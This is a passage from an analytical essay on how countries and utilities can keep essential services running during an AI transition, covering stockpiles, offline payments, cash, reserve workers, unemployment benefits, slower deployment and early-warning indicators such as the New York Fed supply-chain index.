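The Swiss system has the better record in use. The government released fuel in 2018 because the Rhine was too low for fully loaded barges. Each of the three releases covered a shortage of one kind of product, so they don't show how the system would cope with several shortages at once. According to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*, companies sell the goods through their normal channels as they replace them, and inspectors check the stocks periodically. The state steps in only if the private sector can't supply the country, as the office explains in its *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023).

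The conflict in the Middle East reduced oil supplies in 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels* reported that Switzerland had 72 days of aviation fuel instead of the required 90. Stocks are meant to fall in a shortage, so this was not necessarily a failure, but it left 18 fewer days of fuel if supplies fell further. Finland also holds stocks, but it had no fuel shortage in April 2026 mainly because its crude oil and gas come from the North Sea and its refinery can make much more fuel than the country uses.

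Finland's fee raised €38.3 million in 2024, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025). The agency's *Funding* page puts it at about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. For a population of about 5.6 million, the fee would rise from roughly €7 a person in 2024 to €16 in 2027. The stocks also tie up most of a fund worth about €2 billion. If the state could otherwise use the fund to pay off debt at 3 per cent interest, holding it would cost another €60 million a year, or about €11 a person.

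The agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* explains that this money used to come from a fee charged mainly on fossil fuels. The fee was less than one cent per litre of petrol, according to the agency's *Finances* page. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) warned that revenue was falling while spending rose, and that little of the fund was in cash. A law that took effect in April 2026 moved the fee mainly to electricity. The fund can also borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission, which would help buy supplies that Finland needed but had not stored.

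A government can build up stocks much faster than it can train staff, if markets are working. Finland announced in December 2022 that it would buy more grain, and by the end of March 2023 its stocks had grown from six months' supply to nine, according to the agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023).

But someone still has to mill the grain, deliver the flour and sell the bread. Azernews reports that Finland is equipping selected shops with backup generators. The state pays for the generators and the owners cover the other costs. The plan also includes keeping payment and delivery systems running. The shops may be up to 50 kilometres from customers in towns and 150 kilometres in the countryside, so they could be hard to reach when fuel is short, although some of them will sell it.

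### Paying without a data link

Sweden's offline card scheme has been in force since 1 July 2026. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) calls approval by a card's chip a "well-proven technical solution". It was harder to agree who would carry the risk when a shop can't check a customer's account.

Under the agreement, the customer's bank carries the risk on each purchase up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about €180). Each card has a total limit, which should cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping. This limit resets the next time the card is used for an online payment. With a total limit of 3,000 kronor, for example, a customer could spend 1,800 kronor on one day and 1,200 on another. The chip would then refuse further purchases until the connection returned.

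The scheme doesn't cover every customer or purchase. It excludes contactless payments, and the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) limits fuel purchases to staffed petrol stations. Banks don't have to offer offline cards to customers they wouldn't allow to overdraw. Most of these customers are under 18, but widespread job losses could add adults to the group. Some older cards also started with lower limits, so banks have to raise the limits or replace the cards.

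People's habits may be a bigger obstacle. Habbe (2026), in *Betalkortet försvinner*, points out that physical cards are disappearing from Swedish wallets, while phone payments may not work when the network is down. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) makes it a priority to extend offline payments to Swish, Sweden's main phone payment service, but for now the bank is only studying whether this is feasible.

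Iceland introduced a similar scheme in July 2026, with a limit of 50,000 krónur per card, or roughly €350. Customers with older cards have to activate offline payments by making a payment with their PIN, according to RegAlert's *Offline Card Payments* (2026). People who always pay by phone could easily miss this step. Even so, Sweden and Iceland are ahead of most countries in the OMFIF survey, where offline payments were usually limited or missing.

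**Cash** is a cheaper buffer. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) advises households to keep 1,000 kronor (about €90) per adult for a week of essential purchases. The Banco de España suggests €70 to €100 per household member, according to GPA's *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve* (2026). At 2 per cent interest, keeping €90 at home costs less than €2 a year in lost interest, although households without savings may not be able to spare the €90.

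Cash worked during Spain's blackout where shops could still open. It could become less useful if people stopped carrying it, because shops and banks would have little reason to keep handling it. The Riksbank therefore asks people to use cash regularly. It also asks them to hold cards from two different networks, advice supported by Canada's Rogers outage, when some shops could still take credit cards after debit cards had failed.

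All the electronic methods need power. In Spain, a card terminal's battery lasted about 24 hours in use, so a seven-day offline scheme would not last through a week-long blackout unless shops had generators. A country that wants shops to keep selling food for a week without power needs both Sweden's offline cards and Finland's generators.

### Trained people in reserve

In the earlier example of a waterworks that had to run by hand, five operators each had to work 67 hours a week to keep two people on duty. If the company had also trained and licensed three of its maintenance staff as operators, each of the eight would have worked 42 hours. Cross-training is fairly cheap because these people are already on the payroll. However, while those three worked as operators, nobody would have done their usual maintenance, so the arrangement might have worked for a month and then caused new faults.

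Reserve lists draw on people outside the organisation. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that US states brought back retired COBOL programmers in 2020 to keep benefit systems running. Many payments were still late, but Price thinks the failure could have been much worse without the programmers. Price fears that AI could create a similar shortage of workers in other essential jobs, because students may avoid a career they expect to disappear and employers may stop training people too soon. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later.

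Price proposes programmes that train people for essential occupations, record what they know and keep their skills current. The COBOL case shows that recalling retired experts can help, but the states improvised the recall, and fewer of those experts are available each year. A planned reserve would need paid practice shifts, current licences and a quick way to assign people. In Britain, about 40,000 former health workers offered to return to the National Health Service in spring 2020, but only around 5,000 had jobs there by July, because hospitals needed fewer of them than they had feared and the checks and placements took time.

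Mutual aid, in which organisations lend each other staff, has a longer record. Tens of thousands of workers from other companies helped restore power after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Mutual aid costs little between emergencies because each utility already pays its staff. It works best when a disaster is local, and would work badly if most utilities had cut the same jobs in the same few years.

### Benefits that rise with unemployment

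Unemployment benefits protect infrastructure indirectly, by letting people keep paying their bills. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) found that spending fell by about 6 per cent when people lost their jobs and began receiving benefits, and by another 12 per cent when the benefits ran out. If unemployment lasts, extending benefits may therefore protect utilities' income more than paying a higher amount at the start.

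Total spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically as more people claim. The United States also has a programme that extends each person's benefits, usually by 13 weeks. The basic version starts in a state when the share of insured workers on benefits is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average in the same season of the previous two years. States can add other triggers.

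The comparison with earlier years could prevent the extension from starting in a gradual AI transition. If the share were 4.5 per cent one year, 5 per cent the next and 5.5 per cent in the third, the first two years would average 4.75 per cent. The third year's share would have to reach 5.7 per cent to start the extension, so people would get no extra weeks under the basic rule. A sudden jump from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent would start the extension. A rule based only on the current level would avoid this problem, but could keep the extension running for years in a state where unemployment was always high.

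Young people who never find a first job are usually ineligible for unemployment insurance, because it depends on past earnings. US payroll data suggest that AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, so this gap could be large. Automatic rules remove the wait for a vote in Congress, but benefit offices still have to process claims and pay people on time, which many could not do in 2020.

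### What Carnegie and RAND propose

In their agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with attacks over those connections ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to introduce AI using established practices for risky technology, and to do so now, while heavy investment in AI can help pay for them. Experience with the internet supports adding safeguards early, but it doesn't show which ones will work for AI or how soon it will be too late to add them.

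Jackson's proposals for RAND cover everyone from individuals to national governments. Some rest on much better evidence than others:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep a way to run infrastructure without AI, including by hand | Good. Norsk Hydro, Ukrainian power companies and a Kansas waterworks did this after cyberattacks |
| Limit how quickly AI agents can act and which systems they can reach | Partial. Canada's Rogers outage began when staff removed a traffic limit, but that did not involve AI agents |
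| Be ready to find the cause of an incident quickly | Good evidence of the need, since diagnosis took up most of the 2025 euro settlement outage |
| Stop one customer's AI in a data centre without closing the whole centre | Untested. Jackson notes that operators find it hard to tell one customer's harmful activity from everyone else's |
| Let the public report AI misbehaviour | Weak. The model is a US anti-terrorism scheme whose reports were of limited accuracy |

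Jackson acknowledges that maintaining manual and older systems alongside AI costs money, but argues that nations can gain a competitive advantage by coping better with AI accidents. In one example, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5 per cent lower costs from accidents eventually overtakes the country that adopted it first. The figures are invented, so the example shows only how a small advantage could add up over time.

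Drills would be a good place to start because they show whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) suggests that small operators hold a "Day Without Internet" and run essential services without their usual connections. A rural waterworks that can't afford advanced cyber defences could probably manage this, and even a failed drill would show what needs repair.

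The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations based on discussions with nearly 70 participants, including stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI in defence. Basic cybersecurity is well tried, but the case for AI defences deserves more caution because the coalition is an industry group whose members include companies that sell security products.

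### The case against more buffers

Buffers cost money every year, but most of the shocks they cover never happen. In Ortiz's model, lean inventories made manufacturers more profitable in normal times. If every company doubled its stock of everything, customers would pay for the extra storage and get little protection. Losing many of Ford's sites would have had no impact, which is a good argument against doubling stock everywhere.

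Stocks also age. Rotating them, by selling the oldest goods first, works for goods that people use steadily but poorly for those they need mainly in a crisis. Each item waits about as long as the stock would last at normal use, so grain from a nine-month stock is about nine months old when it leaves the store, which is fine. But a country that uses 1 million protective masks in a normal year and stores 10 million will end up with ten-year-old masks even if it rotates them perfectly. When Finland opened its stockpile in 2020, many of the masks were a decade old and some were in poor condition, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

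A fallback that nobody tests may not work when it is needed. In 2025, several Spanish hydroelectric plants that were supposed to be able to start on their own did not do so reliably. The offices that run emergency systems can also fall behind. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Digital transformation* notes seven years of criticism of the country's supply office for its organisation and, above all, for how little it has digitised. The government began a reform in 2022.

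The objection I find hardest to answer is that buffers tend to protect against the previous shock. Switzerland's compulsory stocks of food, energy, medicines and industrial goods would help greatly in a blockade, but they would not help a bank restart its payment software or a waterworks replace its operators. Finland has tried to widen its preparations, and the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* describes more than 50 projects in areas including digital security, energy and water. Even so, most of Finland's emergency fund is in stored goods.

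General-purpose buffers, such as cash, generators and people who can run a plant by hand, are useful whatever caused the failure, but they solve only part of the problem. Stockpiling a particular chemical or spare part is easier to justify when it is essential, hard to replace and cheap to store.

### Slower deployment as a buffer

A utility can also gain time by introducing AI slowly. A fault in the new software is an inconvenience while the old system and its operators are still in place, but it can stop the service once they are gone. Starting with one plant also limits how many customers a mistake can affect.

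Running the old system alongside the new one costs whatever the new system would have saved. If control software might save a waterworks $300,000 a year, a two-year trial would cost $600,000. If a serious failure would cost the town $10 million, the trial pays only if it lowers the chance of one by more than six percentage points. That is plausible for software that controls chemical doses but very unlikely for billing software.

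Sharma and Pursiainen propose four levels of human oversight, matched to different kinds of infrastructure by task complexity, risk and the severity of a failure. Utility Dive reports that US and allied security agencies advise operators to assess whether they need AI, and what could go wrong, before connecting it to physical equipment. Under either approach, a utility could adopt AI faster in its offices than in its control room.

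Delay can make a service less safe as well as more expensive. Automatic switches helped Chattanooga finish restoring power up to 17 hours sooner after a storm, and a city that was still studying them would have had longer blackouts. Postponing a security patch leaves a known flaw open. A cautious utility may also depend on less cautious suppliers, as employers discovered when Workday failed.

In Levy Yeyati's model, a slower transition keeps more displaced workers in the labour force because the queue for retraining stays shorter. A utility would gain in the same way only if it used the extra time to train people. If it spent two years on careful trials but froze hiring, it would end up with better software and fewer operators who could take over from that software.

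## Which warning signs are worth monitoring

A utility that stops hiring while it tests new software can go for years without noticing a problem. A warning would help only if it came early enough for the utility to train replacements. The same condition applies to any indicator:

`notice before the failure > reporting delay + time to decide + time to act`

In 2021, chip buyers had a few days' stock and a three-month wait for new chips, so a low-stock alarm would have come almost three months after they needed to reorder.

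Whether an indicator gives enough warning depends on the response. PJM's auction in December 2025 gave 18 months' notice of a shortfall in grid reserves. That is too short to build a transmission line but long enough to agree with data centres on when they will cut their power use. Surveys of AI adoption may give longer notice, but they don't show which services are losing their buffers.

### The New York Fed's supply-chain index

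The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly Global Supply Chain Pressure Index combines 27 variables, according to Air Freight News' *Global supply-chain pressure hits record low, NY Fed gauge shows*. Most come from surveys that ask manufacturers in seven economies about delivery times, unfilled orders and stocks of materials. The rest are prices for sea and air freight. The bank's economists remove the estimated effect of demand, then calculate how far the variables move together. Zero is the historical average, and each point above or below it is one standard deviation, a measure of how far readings usually are from the average.

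The index jumped in spring 2020, fell back later that year and climbed for most of 2021. It was 4.43 in December 2021 and 1.28 in September 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *紐約聯儲行指9月全球供應鏈壓力上升* (2026). If readings followed a bell curve, about one month in ten would be 1.28 or higher.

Nobody could have used the index as a warning in 2021, because the New York Fed first published it in January 2022. The recalculated figures were already well above average by spring 2021, which would have been early enough for a shop ordering Christmas stock but too late for some carmakers, which had begun to halt production for lack of chips in January 2021.

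The index gave no warning of the next shock either. In November 2025 it was slightly below average, at −0.16 (YCharts, *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index*). By May 2026 it had reached 1.81. In *NY Fed says supply chain pressures eased in June*, Derby (2026) attributes the rise to the war in the Middle East and the near standstill of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. GEP (2025), which sells purchasing software, publishes a rival index based on a monthly survey of 27,000 businesses. GEP calls it a leading indicator, but it also showed slack supply chains in November 2025. A survey of manufacturers can't fairly be expected to predict a war, but a utility that relied on either index would have had no reason to add to its stocks.

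Publication takes time too. The September figure came out on 6 October, so a disruption that began on 1 September would first have appeared in the index 35 days later. A waterworks with 30 days' worth of chemicals would already have run out. Later revisions can change past readings. In November 2023 the lowest reading on record was −1.74, for October, but Trading Economics' *Supply Chain Pressure Index* now lists the record low as −1.58, in May 2023.

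Surveys also measure whether companies are stockpiling. GEP's gauge of stockpiling in North America more than doubled between September and October 2026, and reports of shortages were above average for the eighth month running, according to EconoTimes' *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (2026). A rise in stockpiling is hard to interpret because it protects the companies that do it but can leave less for everyone else.

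### Signs closer to the failure

A waterworks can learn more from its own storeroom than from a global index. These are five indicators that measure buffers or dependencies directly, with the situation in the United States unless the table says otherwise:

| Indicator | Who has the figures | Is the notice long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Days of treatment chemicals held | Each waterworks | Yes, if the stock lasts longer than it takes to get a replacement delivery |
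| Operator vacancies | Each utility; public figures cover only broad industries | Usually not |
| First benefit payments made on time | The Labor Department publishes them by state | Not in a sudden surge, but late payments in quiet times are an early sign |
| Security patches not yet installed | Each company | Often, though AI may shorten it |
| Operators relying on one AI or cloud supplier | Apparently nobody across all sectors; EU supervisors for finance | Yes, since contracts change slowly |

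If a plant uses two tonnes of a chemical a day and its backup supplier needs 20 days to deliver, the low-stock alarm should go off at 40 tonnes. But delivery may take much longer if ten neighbouring plants call the same supplier, and only someone who could see all their stocks would notice that risk in advance. A 2018 US law requires waterworks serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including how they store chemicals. The waterworks tell the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done the assessment but don't have to submit it.

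Vacancy rates could be misleading during an AI transition. If managers abolish jobs they expect software to do, a plant has fewer people but no vacancies. Suppose a large plant has 12 experienced operators, needs at least eight, loses one a year and trains nobody. It falls below eight in the fifth year. If a recruit needs five years to learn to run the plant, managers have to start training people now, when the vacancy rate is zero. A better indicator is the number of qualified operators they expect to have at the end of the training period.

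**Benefit payments** have the best public data of the five. In a crisis, the weekly count of new claims gives a much earlier warning than the share of benefits paid on time, which falls only after an office has missed its deadline. In quiet times, however, late payments suggest that an office has no spare capacity. New York's late payments in 2025 are reason enough for the state to hire and train staff before the next surge.

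A backlog of uninstalled patches would have been a useful warning at Equifax before its 2017 data breach. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of flaws that attackers are using, but not which companies have repaired them. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the White House postponed the signing of a draft executive order that would have set up a clearinghouse for flaws and repairs. A company could also have a short backlog because it installs patches with too little testing, so the backlog needs to be tracked alongside the share of changes that cause an outage.

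The number of operators that depend on one supplier shows how many services could fail together, though not when. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts for supervisors. That November, the supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The registers don't cover waterworks or grocers, so they would miss a model or cloud service that the finance, water and grocery sectors all share.

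The United States recently gave up one way to learn about such dependencies when CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators, including one that examined reliance on outside suppliers (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). The agency said it wanted to reduce redundancy. Tatyana Bolton of the OT Cyber Coalition blamed "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The next month, CISA promised "data-driven guidance" on dependence on suppliers in a strategic plan that mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Such guidance may help a company examine its own suppliers, but it won't produce a national count of these dependencies.

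### What the president's science advisers proposed

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a more complete system of measurement in its February 2024 *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience*. The strategy starts with minimum service levels that each sector should maintain even during a failure, such as no more than 50,000 people going without water, power, food or communications for more than seven days. This combines recovery time with the number of people affected, so an operator can test whether it would meet the standard.

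PCAST also suggested ten leading indicators. Several of them measure buffers directly:

- how long an operator needs to rebuild a system from nothing
- whether it can work without the internet
- how well staff can run equipment by hand, and how often they practise
- which suppliers would harm a whole sector if they failed.

Operators would report these voluntarily to the federal agency for their sector, which would publish totals. PCAST also wanted tests in which operators spent at least 24 hours without the internet, and at least 24 hours without their automated controls.

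The most ambitious proposal was a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, a classified map of dependencies and single points of failure. A similar government effort, the National Asset Database, grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. The methods later improved, but in 2022 officials and operators still told GAO that the resulting priority list was of little use. Besides listing sites, an observatory would need to record what each one depends on and how long it can do without it.

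One of PCAST's recommendations became policy in April 2024, when President Biden ordered CISA to identify the organisations whose failure could do the most widespread harm. Much of what was needed to carry out the others has since weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the council under which companies and officials had discussed infrastructure confidentially, and later that year it closed a public service for infrastructure data. TechTarget reported that the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut funding by 73 per cent for the centre that PCAST wanted to lead work on the observatory. The map would be classified, so outsiders might not know if someone had built it anyway.

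A replacement for the council arrived in mid-2026 and allows groups from several sectors to discuss how they depend on each other, which would suit PCAST's purpose. But it lacks the liability protections that made companies willing to share information with regulators, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). PCAST's basic argument has lasted better than its proposals. Geller's *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (2026) reports that the US government's strategy has moved from preventing attacks towards coping with them.

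### Exercises as measurements

An exercise can measure a buffer before anyone needs it, provided the organisers record how long each service lasts. GridEx VIII, the latest in a series of North American grid exercises, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, and senior officials held a discussion the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes an exercise designed around a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The scenario also included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

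In the lessons released in March 2026, NERC recommended that military bases and power companies develop a shared understanding of how much the bases depend on electricity. It also called for better communication between grid coordinators and industry leaders in a large emergency, and for technology to deal with drones. These are sensible preparations for an attack, but they don't show how many hours a control room could run with half its staff.

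The European Central Bank (ECB) came closer to a measurement with its 2024 cyber stress test. It asked 109 banks how they would respond to an attack that had damaged the databases of their main systems, and required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test. The ECB found that banks generally had plans in place, but that some needed to get better at meeting their own recovery targets and assessing their dependence on technology suppliers. It did not publish results for individual banks, so customers can't tell which did badly.

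Exercise Pegasus simulated a pandemic across the UK's four nations in autumn 2025. A pandemic takes staff from many sectors at once, but mostly for a short time. None of these three exercises was designed to test several sectors losing the same AI service, or losing trained staff permanently. Such a test could begin in one city, where a waterworks, a bank and a food distributor would each switch off their AI tools for the same 24 hours, with a third of their operators absent, and record what stopped first. They should probably use simulators and duplicate systems for the first attempt.

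### False alarms, secrecy and targets

Rare failures produce many false alarms even when an indicator is fairly accurate. Suppose a serious shortage happens once in ten years, and a monthly indicator has a 90 per cent chance of catching it and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any other month. Over 120 months it would give about six false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about 13 per cent of alarms would be right:

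`0.9 / (0.9 + 119 × 0.05) ≈ 0.13`

That is high enough to justify a cheap response, such as ordering chemicals two weeks early, but far too low to justify closing a plant or calling in reserve staff from other cities. A utility could decide in advance which cheap steps to take after the first alarm, and take the expensive ones only if a second indicator confirms it.

Deciding how much to publish is harder. A public list of waterworks with three days of chemicals and one qualified operator would help their customers demand better, but it would also help an attacker choose a target. PCAST's compromise was to publish figures for a whole sector, but averages can hide the most vulnerable plants. If 90 waterworks hold 33 days' stock and ten hold three days', the average is a comfortable 30 days. Publishing the share of plants below a safe minimum would reveal the problem without identifying the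 plants.

Indicators can also stop working once they become targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A benefit office can raise its on-time score by paying new, easy claims and leaving old ones unpaid for months, because the score counts only paid claims. A second figure, such as the age of the oldest unpaid claims, would make this much easier to spot. PCAST tried to limit the problem by opposing fixed targets in regulation, but operators that face no target may ignore a bad result.
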